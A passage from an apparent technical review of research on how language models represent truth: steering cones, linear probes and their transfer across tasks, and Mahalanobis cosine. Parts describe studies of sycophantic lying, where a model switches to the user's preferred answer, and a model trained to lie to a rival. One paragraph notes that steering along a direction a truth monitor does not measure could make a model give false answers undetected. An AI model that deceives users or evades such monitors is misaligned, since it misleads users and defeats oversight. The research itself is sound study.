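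All three datasets contain only affirmative statements. For such statements, t_G and t_P both point from false to true, so a vector that changes the answers could lie along either of them or between them. t_G and t_P could even be two edges of a cone. Testing the cones on negated statements would help distinguish these possibilities.

The prompts also always pair "Yes" with true and "No" with false, so a vector that only made the model more likely to agree would have the same effect on them as one that changed its assessment of the statement. Instructing the model to answer "No" to true statements and "Yes" to false ones could distinguish these effects.

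Yu and colleagues have some evidence that their vectors affect more than one English word. Using "true" and "false" as the answers made no significant difference. When the models could answer with any word, they occasionally answered in another language after an intervention, for instance with "Sí" or "Nein". Yu and colleagues suggest that the representation may not depend on the choice of words, but say this needs more investigation. This evidence doesn't rule out a vector for agreement, since "Sí" expresses agreement just as "Yes" does.

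### Three losses

Difference in means computes a vector from average activations, without measuring how the vector affects the model's output. The cone method instead searches for vectors that have the desired effect. It starts with candidate vectors and a loss that measures how far their effect is from the desired one. It calculates how a small change to each number in the vectors would affect the loss, adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The model's weights don't change.

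The loss has three parts,

L = a·L_add + b·L_ablate + c·L_retain,

where a, b and c set how much each part counts. For the first two, Yu and colleagues discard the model's scores for every word except "Yes" and "No", so the probabilities of these two words add up to one.

The addition loss uses false statements, to which the model normally answers "No". The experimenter adds v to the activations and computes

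L_add = −average of log P(Yes).

If adding v raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.9, that statement contributes a loss of 0.11, compared with 2.30 if the probability stays at 0.1.

The ablation loss uses true statements, to which the model normally answers "Yes". The experimenter removes the component along v and computes

L_ablate = −average of log[1 − P(Yes)].

This is small when the model now answers "No".

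The retention loss uses general instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. Let p₀ be the model's usual probabilities for the next word and p_v its probabilities during the intervention. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them over 30 tokens of output:

L_retain = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀/p_v),

where the sum runs over all possible next words.

Each part of the loss excludes vectors that the other parts would allow. With the addition loss alone, the search could return a vector that pushes the model towards "Yes" even though the model's activations normally have no component along it. Ablating such a vector would do nothing, so the ablation loss would be high. Without the retention loss, the search could return a vector whose removal damages the model so badly that "No" becomes more probable than "Yes".

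Setting a vector's component to zero can push a true statement well past the average false one, and the search does not penalise vectors for which this happens. It may even select for them, because they switch answers very effectively. Replacing the component with its mean during training would make this less likely.

### Finding the right layer

A single direction is a one-dimensional cone, so Yu and colleagues began by training one vector at a time. They did this at every layer and for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, and measured how many answers switched. They reasoned that if no single direction works at a given layer, a larger cone is unlikely to work there.

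The switching rate rose steeply in the middle of each model, peaked between 60 and 75 per cent of the way through the layers (roughly layers 24 to 30 in a 40-layer model), and fell sharply in the last layers. The effects were strongest at the final token. The search for larger cones therefore covered only this part of the network, which also saved computing time.

These layers come later than the ones in which other researchers have read truth. Bürger and colleagues, for example, used a layer only 38 per cent of the way through LLaMA3-8B. The final token here is also different, because it is the one from which the model produces its answer rather than the statement's full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at that position in LLaMA-2-13B already encode the answer.

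A vector found late in the network and at the final token could therefore affect the model's answer without affecting any earlier representation of whether the statement is true. This is only a possibility, because comparing depths across models is imprecise. A useful test would be whether the vectors can also separate true from false statements at the full stop, when the prompt doesn't ask for a judgement.

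### Building a cone and testing its interior

For larger cones, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, from two to five.
2. Record the targets, which are "Yes" for false statements after addition, "No" for true statements after ablation, and the model's usual output for the general instructions.
3. Train k vectors to reduce the loss while keeping them orthonormal.
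4. Intervene along directions in the resulting cone and record whether the model's answers switch.

Keeping the vectors perpendicular prevents the search from returning five nearly identical copies of one good vector.

Yu and colleagues want every direction in the cone to switch the model's answer, not only the basis vectors at its edges. Two vectors that each switch an answer might interfere with each other when combined, because the later layers of a model are nonlinear. To check, they drew 64 random sets of non-negative coefficients for each cone, used each set to combine the basis vectors, rescaled the result to length one and intervened along it. They also list 16 samples during training in their settings, which suggests that the search optimized combinations as well as the basis vectors.

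Sixty-four samples cover a five-dimensional cone only thinly and unevenly. The middle of the cone, where all five coefficients are equal, is 63 degrees from each edge. If the coefficients are uniformly distributed between zero and one, a random sample typically lies only about 27 degrees from the middle. Samples close to an edge are very rare because they need one large coefficient and four tiny ones.

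So the test mainly examines the cone's interior, as intended, but gives little information about how well each basis vector works alone. In the two-dimensional example above, the middle direction had the largest effect because ablating it removed both components. A cone could similarly have an excellent average even if one basis vector is rather weak. Yu and colleagues report that the individual directions steer the model reliably, but their table gives only averages over random samples.

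### Switching rates in two models

The table shows the average answer switching rates, in per cent, for the two models with the clearest results at that size.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

Ablating a random direction from the five-dimensional cone switched every answer in Qwen2.5-7B and all but a few per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Yu and colleagues conclude that both models have a cone of at least five dimensions that affects how they answer factual questions. In the smallest models they tested, however, the switching rates for larger cones were much lower.

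This result counts against the claim that only one direction can change the answer. Directions in a five-dimensional cone can be up to 90 degrees apart, so they are not all slight variations on a single vector. If each basis vector works on its own, as the paper reports, then removing any one of five perpendicular components is enough to make the model deny that Paris is in France.

Five dimensions is a lower bound, because the search stopped there. Appapogu and colleagues judge a recovered representation by whether it contains only the intended concept and whether it covers all of that concept. The cone experiments don't test coverage, so many more directions outside the cone could work equally well.

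Yu and colleagues also write that increasing the number of dimensions generally improves the model's response to the interventions. Their table doesn't support this, because the rate is already 100 per cent with one dimension in both models. The results do show that a larger cone can work about as well as a single direction, which is enough for the argument about uniqueness.

It isn't entirely clear which method produced the one-dimensional results. The text describes a one-dimensional cone as a trained vector, but the published table labels the one-dimensional column "DIM", for difference in means. This affects the comparison between the two methods, but not the figures at two or more dimensions.

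The switching rate covers only ablation. The paper's definition of a truth direction also requires the share of switched answers to rise steadily as the experimenter adds more of the vector. The paper gives no separate rates for addition or for different strengths, so there is stronger evidence for the effect of removing these directions than for the effect of adding them.

Detecting whether a statement is true may take fewer dimensions than the cone has, since the number of directions that help with detection needn't match the number that can change an answer. In the smaller model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found that a second dimension added almost nothing when he separated true from false affirmative statements. On pairs of common facts, the AUROC was 0.938 with one dimension and 0.931 with two. However, he chose the second dimension because the pairs differed most along it after the first,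 not because of its effect on answers.

### What stayed the same

Yu and colleagues checked for general damage on 200 ordinary instructions, also from Alpaca. The mean divergence was 0.026 for Qwen-7B, 0.031 for Gemma-9B, 0.038 for Qwen-14B and 0.045 for Gemma-2B. The paper gives no figure for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Suppose a model is equally likely to continue with either of two words. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 62 and 38 per cent, the divergence is about 0.03. If it changes them to 71 and 29 per cent, the divergence is about 0.1, the limit above which they rejected a cone. If the published figures are averages per token, the typical change was therefore noticeable but small, and would often leave the most likely word in place.

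The training loss penalized changes on instructions from the same dataset, so the search succeeded partly because it was trained to avoid them. The paper also reports only one figure per model, so it is unclear whether five-dimensional cones change the output more than single directions do. A harder test would use prompts more like the factual questions, such as yes-or-no questions about preferences or the content of a story.

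The same method found cones in both the Qwen and Gemma families. The abstract describes this as generalizing across model architectures, but it doesn't mean that a cone from one model works in another. The paper leaves open how far the results depend on architecture or further training.

### Two concepts without a cone

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues report that they also tried to find cones for sentiment and toxicity, and failed both times.

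For sentiment, they trained on 10,662 one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and found no meaningful cone. This is surprising because Tigges and colleagues had already found a single direction that changes how models process positive and negative reviews. Sentiment may have a direction but no larger cone, or the method may not suit sentiment. The truth experiments have a convenient one-word output, "Yes" or "No", but the paper doesn't say how the sentiment experiment defined success.

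For toxicity, the researchers used ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless phrases about minority groups. The search for a cone needs examples of the desired output as targets, and to produce these they first needed a single direction that worked. They tried a difference in means and a second vector from comparing the activations of two models. The difference in means didn't produce the toxic text they needed, and ablating the second vector made the output unintelligible. Without good targets, they couldn't train a valid cone.

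The sentiment result is the more informative of the two because it suggests that the method doesn't find a cone for every concept. If it did, finding one for truth would mean very little. But a single failure on a different kind of task is a weak control. A better control would keep the factual statements and the "Yes" and "No" answers, divide the statements into two groups at random, and search for a cone that switches the answers in only one group. If that search succeeded as often, the success with truth would be better evidence of the optimization's power than of how the model represents truth.

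### A strong direction, but not all of the structure

Yu and colleagues partly support the earlier work on single directions. They conclude that difference in means finds a direction with a strong causal effect on how models answer factual questions, but that it misses some of the structure behind those answers. They base this on further perpendicular directions they found, which also steer the model and overlap little with the difference in means.

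They also concede that several working directions don't prove that truth is represented nonlinearly. They argue only against a single dimension, and a cone is compatible with a linear representation in Olah's broader sense.

The paper does not establish what the basis vectors mean. It suggests that they might correspond to components of factual reasoning, such as certainty, or to particular kinds of fact, such as those about geography or time, but so far these are guesses. It proposes grouping the statements that each vector affects most, or comparing the vectors with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many simpler parts.

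The five vectors may have no individual meanings. The loss rewards a vector for switching answers and leaving other outputs alone, but not for matching a concept a person would recognize. If the region of working directions is wider than the cone, the same five vectors could rotate together and still fit inside it, giving the cone different edges that work equally well. Repeating the search from several random starting points would be a simple check. If it kept returning the same five vectors, they would be much better candidates for real components of the model's reasoning.

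Yu and colleagues raise the practical concern that someone who wanted a model to give false answers could intervene along a direction perpendicular to the best-known truth direction, and a monitor that measured only that truth direction might not detect the change. This concern doesn't depend on what the vectors mean.

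## The case for many directions of differing generality

Yu and colleagues computed their cones from plain statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and most other truth directions so far also come from short factual sentences. Other researchers have compared directions from much more varied tasks, such as trivia, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Some conclude that a language model has a separate truth direction for each kind of task. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue instead that truth directions vary in generality, from ones that work for almost every kind of statement to ones that work for only one kind.

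### Different skills, different directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a probe that detects a model's errors in one task also detects them in others. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict that mark from the activations. Their ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and sentences with ambiguous pronouns.

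The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, probes at these tokens had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 at the last token of the reply.

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. They took the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so a reversed ranking also counted as a success. Most probes did better than chance, but usually no better than a simple measure of the model's confidence, the lowest score it gave to any token of its answer. This weakens the evidence for a shared direction. Probes clearly transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

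The comparison with confidence is a useful warning that a probe could do fairly well on a new task just by measuring how confident the model is. It doesn't rule out a general truth direction, because if the model used one to choose its answers, its output scores would contain some of the same information, and a probe might not outperform those scores.

Detecting a model's own errors is also different from detecting false statements in its input. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may represent this as true. A probe trained to detect errors then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could easily differ between trivia and arithmetic. Poor transfer by such a probe is therefore only limited evidence about how models represent statements they can judge correctly.

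### Probes that look perpendicular

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a model's own errors and looked for a geometric explanation of how well the probes transferred between tasks. They used seven datasets and mainly the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes trained on any one of three general-knowledge datasets worked fairly well on the other two. Probes trained on biology questions or arithmetic mostly did not transfer.

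Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for two of the general-knowledge sets had a similarity above 0.7 and also transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues describe the probes as nearly orthogonal and conclude that each task has its own geometry of truth.

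A cosine below 0.5 is a loose standard for "nearly orthogonal", because a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two random vectors in the activations' 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate much more similarity than expected by chance.

They also trained sparse probes, which use a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15 per cent of the coordinates they used. But two sparse probes can use different coordinates to measure the same thing. When several coordinates carry the same information, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the training data can determine which one.

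The strongest part of their case is that training on several tasks didn't help with a new one. Azizian and colleagues compared the following with a probe trained on the target task:

- A probe trained on the other six tasks did substantially worse.
- The best weighted combination of the six other probes, with weights fitted to the target task, also did worse.
- A mixture of 16 small neural networks trained on the other six tasks did no better than the linear probe trained on them.
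- A probe trained on all seven tasks, including the target, did only slightly worse.

Only one method reliably kept the share of wrong answers it labelled correct below 30 per cent on an unseen task, and it recognized just 24 per cent of the correct answers.

In the last comparison in the list, however, one vector detected errors in all seven tasks almost as well as seven separate vectors. Azizian and colleagues note that adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. They take this as further evidence that the probes are nearly perpendicular, since overlapping probes would have interfered with one another.

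A sum of unrelated directions can look like a general truth direction. Suppose each of seven perpendicular directions separates right from wrong answers on its own task, with the average scores six standard deviations apart, and contributes only noise on the other six tasks. On any one task, the sum keeps the same distance between the averages but adds the noise from all seven directions, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. The averages are then about 2.3 standard deviations apart, which still gives an AUROC of about 0.95 if the scores follow bell curves. A vector that works on every task in its training data might therefore be a sum of seven task-specific directions.

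Testing on new tasks can help distinguish a bundle from a shared direction, because there is no reason to expect a bundle to work on a task that contributed nothing to it. The probes in this study failed that test, but Liu and colleagues' probes, trained on 41 datasets, did much better on unseen tasks than a probe trained on one dataset. Seven tasks may be too few to separate what they share from what is particular to each.

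Low cosines don't always prevent transfer, either. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the first version of a paper later revised and retitled, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed one direction for correct answers from science questions, one from biology questions and one from TruthfulQA. No two directions from the same model had a cosine above about 0.31, and most cosines were below 0.17.

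In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the science, biology and TruthfulQA directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Yet choosing answers to biology questions with the science direction was about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by the model's own probabilities. The biology direction brought no improvement, perhaps because it came from few and sometimes unclear examples. Its low cosine similarity with the science direction may therefore partly reflect noise. On TruthfulQA, the science direction improved accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 42 for TruthfulQA's own direction.

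One possible reason is that the familiar answer is often wrong on TruthfulQA but more often right on ordinary tests. If truth contributes a vector u and familiarity contributes v, the direction separating true from false answers would be roughly u + v on ordinary tests and u − v on TruthfulQA. As with affirmative and negated statements, these two directions are perpendicular whenever u and v are equally long, even though both contain u.

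### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared kinds of truth more systematically, mainly in the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.3-70B. They had another language model write simple true claims of four kinds, then make the claims false in various ways so that probes couldn't rely on the word "not". For ethical truth, they used an existing collection of short descriptions of actions.

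| Kind of truth | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| ethical | the correct verdict on an action | the opposite verdict |

Each claim appeared as the model's reply to a request, such as one for a fact. The probes used logistic regression on layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

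Ying and colleagues also built a dataset of sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. They first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and medicine. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the expert preferred a different answer and the model switched to it. The matching honest example had the same question and biography, but the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement. The model switched in only 8.5 per cent of cases, and less often when it had been confident.

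Another dataset contained expectation-inverted lying, in which the context calls for a false statement. On this dataset, a probe that detects whether a statement is literally true should give different results from one that detects whether the statement is what the situation requires.

Probes transferred well between most kinds of truth. For instance, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims, but only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on sycophantic lying also did poorly on definitional claims, with an AUROC of 0.60.

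A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. It also did about as well as the best single-dataset probe on existing tests of honesty that weren't in its training data. The second result matters because good performance on the training tasks alone could come from a combination of specific directions, as with the seven error-detection tasks. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even when probes trained on single datasets don't find them.

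The failure on sycophantic lying could be due to the dataset's format rather than to a difference in how the model represents sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. In the other datasets, the reply usually states a claim that is true or false by itself, but in the sycophancy dataset it only names a letter, such as "(A)", and whether it is correct depends on a question much earlier in the text. A useful control would be honest and mistaken answers to the same multiple-choice questions, with no expert's opinion in the prompt.

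*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail on expectation-inverted lying while the truth remains easy to read. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit always matches the expected answer, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. That probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with a rival, where the two are opposites. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

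Jayabahu also found two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were both perfect on conversations with an ally but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with a rival. So whether a probe transfers can depend on which of several equally accurate probes training finds. However, the prompt stated the secret bit, so these probes may have detected a stored copy of it, which is easier than detecting whether a statement about the world is true.

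### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Ying and colleagues answer the argument from orthogonality by saying that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure. It gives equal weight to every dimension of the activation space, including those in which activations hardly vary. Those dimensions have almost no effect on a probe's scores, so two probes can differ completely in them and still classify the same statements as true.

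They use the Mahalanobis cosine instead, which takes the variation into account. For probes u and v and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator, uᵀΣv, is the covariance between the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all dimensions alike, gives the ordinary cosine.

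Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, regardless of whether the statement is true. Take the probes u = (1, 2) and v = (2, −1).

| Activation | Statement | Score on u | Score on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | true | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| (1, −0.1) | true | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| (−1, 0.1) | false | −0.8 | −2.1 |
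| (−1, −0.1) | false | −1.2 | −1.9 |

The probes are exactly perpendicular, because 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0. Yet both give every true statement a positive score and every false one a negative score. The variances of the coordinates are 1 and 0.01, and their covariance is zero, so

cos_Σ(u, v) = (2 × 1 − 2 × 0.01) / √(1.04 × 4.01) ≈ 0.97.

The two probes point in different directions only because of their weights on the second coordinate, which hardly varies. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the effective number for their data is below 200. The data therefore barely constrain most of a probe's weights, so two probes for the same property can easily look unrelated.

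Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This suggests that similarity and transfer were only weakly related in Azizian and colleagues' study partly because of the similarity measure they used.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the distance between a probe's average scores for true and false test statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves and half of the statements are true, then

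AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If it is also possible to separate the test statements very well with the best linear probe v, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe u and v is approximately

cos_Σ(u, v) ≈ s/√(4 + s²).

Both quantities rise with s and then level off at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

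| s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found the same relationship at other layers, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying texts by gender. R² was at least 0.93 in every case, while R² for the ordinary cosine was as low as 0.06. The theory assumes the reference probe is close to the best linear classifier, and R² fell to 0.79 with difference-in-means directions.

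Because the relationship follows from general statistics, an R² of 0.98 would be just as likely whether a model had one truth direction or a hundred. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new task, so researchers can't use it to find out in advance whether an old probe will work there. The relationship does show that a low ordinary cosine doesn't imply separate representations, but it doesn't explain away the errors that probes made on new tasks, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

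The example also shows that two probes can agree on every statement but have different effects when used for steering. Adding u = (1, 2) to an activation moves the second coordinate by 2, which is twenty times its normal size. Adding v = (2, −1) moves it half as far in the opposite direction. If later layers respond to that coordinate, the two interventions could change the model's answers in very different ways.

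### Removing directions one at a time

If general and specific truth directions coexist, a probe trained on one kind of truth will probably use a mixture of both, since both help with its training data. Ying and colleagues separated them by finding the most general directions first and removing them. The procedure, which they call stratified iterative nullspace projection, is as follows:

1. Train a probe on all of the datasets together and save its direction.
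2. Remove the component along that direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until there are five directions.
4. Do the same with smaller groups of related datasets, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional claims.
5. Finally, find four directions for each dataset separately.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on the logical claims to 100 per cent on the examples from a test about insider trading. The later general directions also worked well across the datasets. The directions from the last step were accurate on their own datasets but close to chance on nearly all others.

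The five general directions are perpendicular, which counts against the claim that truth can be read from only one direction. But these results don't show that truth takes up five dimensions, because removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove all the information the probe used. In the earlier two-dimensional example, truth moved activations only along (1, 0), and the best classifier was (0.8, −0.6). Removing the component along that classifier changes the difference between the true and false averages from (2, 0) to (0.72, 0.96). A second probe could still do slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.57, even though truth has only one dimension in this example. With thousands of coordinates, later probes could do much better. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ideal for erasing a concept, and chose it because it finds several accurate directions.

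It is also unclear whether the most specific directions represent truth. After removing everything the datasets share, a probe may be left with quirks of a single dataset, such as how a language model tends to write false claims about fictional characters. Bürger and colleagues suspected something similar when they could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing their plane. Ying and colleagues warn that their generated claims may contain misleading patterns.

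A different experiment provides evidence for directions of intermediate generality. Ying and colleagues used the *LEACE* method to erase all linear information about one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes on the others. The new probes still classified their own kind of statement perfectly, but they transferred well to some other kinds and failed completely on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased kind and the kind used for training. A single truth direction doesn't explain these results, because erasing it should have made it impossible to classify any kind of truth. A separate direction for each kind doesn't explain them either, since erasing one should have left transfer between the remaining kinds unchanged.

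To summarize this pattern, Ying and colleagues treated the activation space as if it were divided into parts, each useful for a particular set of datasets. They then searched for the smallest total amount of shared and separate structure that could explain all the transfer results before and after erasure. In the solution, the largest parts were shared by sets of three to six datasets, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. Most of the space didn't go to a part shared by all datasets or to parts used by only one.

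However, the search may have been biased toward shared parts, because it penalized the total size of the parts, and one part shared by four datasets incurs a smaller penalty than four separate parts. The erasure results are stronger evidence for partial overlap than the estimated sizes are.

### Small effects on the model's answers

Ying and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect what a model says. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions from a dataset called SimpleQA Verified. Each question had a correct answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, so that a person's name, for example, competed with another person's name. They measured

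log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

before and after shifting the activations at layer 15 along each direction. A positive change means that the model favours the correct answer more than before.

The average change was +0.05 for the 14 dataset-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. Both changes are very small. If the correct answer was originally three times as likely as the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would make it 3.15 times as likely, and a change of −0.07 would make it 2.80 times.

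The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for specific directions and −0.11 for the general one, and minimal where it favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions therefore slightly reinforced correct answers but did not correct mistakes. They worked mainly by making wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both correct and wrong answers more likely, with a larger effect on the wrong ones.

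One explanation Ying and colleagues offer is that the test suited the specific directions, many of which came from datasets of facts. The general direction also had to account for sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the preference for correct answers more than the general one did. The ranking might be different on a test of sycophancy.

They also suggest that the general direction could be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the model wouldn't use a general truth direction, although a researcher could still use one to monitor it. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up seven probes works about as well as training one on all seven tasks, which makes this plausible for reading truth from activations. But the steering results don't test the idea directly, because a sum of directions that each help should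 usually help too, unless some of its parts do harm.

How the directions were found may also matter. They all come from trained probes, which Sadeghi and Becker found could be much weaker for steering than differences in means. Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means vector from statements about cities closed most of the gap between true and false answers about Spanish words. Their experiment used a different model and measure, but the contrast makes it hard to conclude from changes of 0.05 and 0.07 that general directions can't steer a model. Repeating the test with differences in means, several strengths and random vectors of the same length would give a clearer answer.

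### Sycophancy in base and chat models

The poor transfer to sycophantic lying seems to depend partly on post-training. Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of two Llama and two Qwen models. In the base versions, probes for sycophantic lying were more similar to probes for other kinds of truth, and each transferred better to the other. The sycophancy dataset's format is unusual for both versions, so format alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

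Ying and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes its representation of sycophantic lies less similar to its representation of other falsehoods, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is correlational and depends on some technical choices. In the Qwen models, the reduced similarity appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

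A study of attention heads points to more overlap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) identified the heads that respond most differently to true and false statements, and those that respond most differently to a user's correct and incorrect opinions. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two groups shared between 40 and 87 per cent of their top heads, compared with about one head expected by chance. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads increased sycophantic answers from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy in judging factual statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent.

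Shared heads don't imply a shared direction, because one head can write different vectors in different situations. When users expressed opinions on contested questions with no factual answer, many of the same heads were active, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. The directions for factual sycophancy and factual errors did overlap. In a Gemma model, difference-in-means probes restricted to the shared part of the activation space transferred between sycophancy and factual falsehood with an AUROC of 0.83. Pandey took activations from the end of the prompt, while Ying and colleagues averaged over the reply, so the two studies may have measured different stages of the model's processing.

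Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. Sycophantic answers fell by 93 per cent in Mistral-7B and by 46 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, but the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and factual falsehood changed by less than 0.05. The results from these two models are hard to reconcile with the idea that chat models are sycophantic because their directions for sycophancy and other falsehoods have moved apart.

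## Do several steering directions show that truth has several dimensions?

Yu and colleagues found cones of five perpendicular vectors whose mixtures nearly always changed a model's answer, and took this as evidence that truth has more than one dimension. The conclusion doesn't follow, because many perpendicular vectors can change the answer even in a model that scores truth along only one direction.

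### Five perpendicular vectors and one readout

The following counterexample is an original construction, not one from the literature. Suppose that the layers after an intervention turn the activation x into a single score, the model's preference for "Yes" over "No":

score = w · x + b.

Here w, the readout direction, is a vector of length one, and b is a constant. The model answers "Yes" when the score is positive. It has only one readout direction, so moving an activation at right angles to w does not change the answer.

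Now choose k orthonormal vectors whose sum points along w:

w = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/√k.

Such vectors exist for any k up to the number of dimensions, because we can turn a set of k perpendicular axes until their diagonal points along w. Any vector of length one in their cone has the form u = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where no λ is negative and the squares of the λs add up to one. No λ can then exceed one, so each is at least as large as its own square, and together they add up to at least one. Therefore

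w · u = (λ₁ + … + λₖ)/√k ≥ 1/√k.

Adding αu to an activation raises the score by at least α/√k, which is 0.447α for a five-dimensional cone. With a large enough α, steering along any direction in the cone changes the answer from "No" to "Yes", even though the model has only one readout direction.

Suppose, as in the earlier ablation example, that true statements average +8 along w, false ones average +2, and the boundary is at +5. Adding 7 times one of the five basis vectors moves an average false statement to 2 + 7 × 0.447 ≈ 5.1, just past the boundary. Adding the same amount of any other direction in the cone moves it further.

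Each basis vector is the sum of w/√5 and a remainder perpendicular to w. The remainder makes up four fifths of the vector's squared length but has no effect on the answer. The part that changes the answer, w/√5, is the same in all five vectors, which are perpendicular to each other only because their remainders differ.

The number of such directions is limited because the squared cosines between w and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most one. No more than five can each have a cosine of 0.447 with w. A hundred could each have a cosine of 0.1, but each would have to be applied at ten times the strength of w to have the same effect.

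*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example with two dimensions. Suppose a model needs the same correction, (1, 0), in every context, and that an error of (e₁, e₂) produces a loss of 2e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂². Without any correction, the error is (1, 0) and the loss is 2. Adding (0, 1) instead leaves an error of (1, −1) and halves the loss to 1, even though (0, 1) is perpendicular to the only correction the model needs.

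Cai and colleagues froze a small reasoning model and trained vectors to reproduce the gains that another copy had made through reinforcement learning. At every layer where they intervened, they kept each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a set of science questions, the model scored 67.5 per cent with the first vector and 62.0 per cent with the eighth. They conclude that the first direction isn't the only effective one, but they warn that the number of working directions isn't an estimate of the dimension of whatever the vectors affect.

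*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a result for small interventions. If changing an activation along a direction n has no effect on the output, then the steering vectors v and v + n work equally well, so nobody can recover a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour. The paper's experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. For truthfulness, adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference in a Llama and a Qwen model. For sentiment, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects in the Llama model. If the effects were linear and strong, vectors pointing in such different directions should have had opposite effects, so perhaps neither had much effect.

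### One readout can also explain ablation

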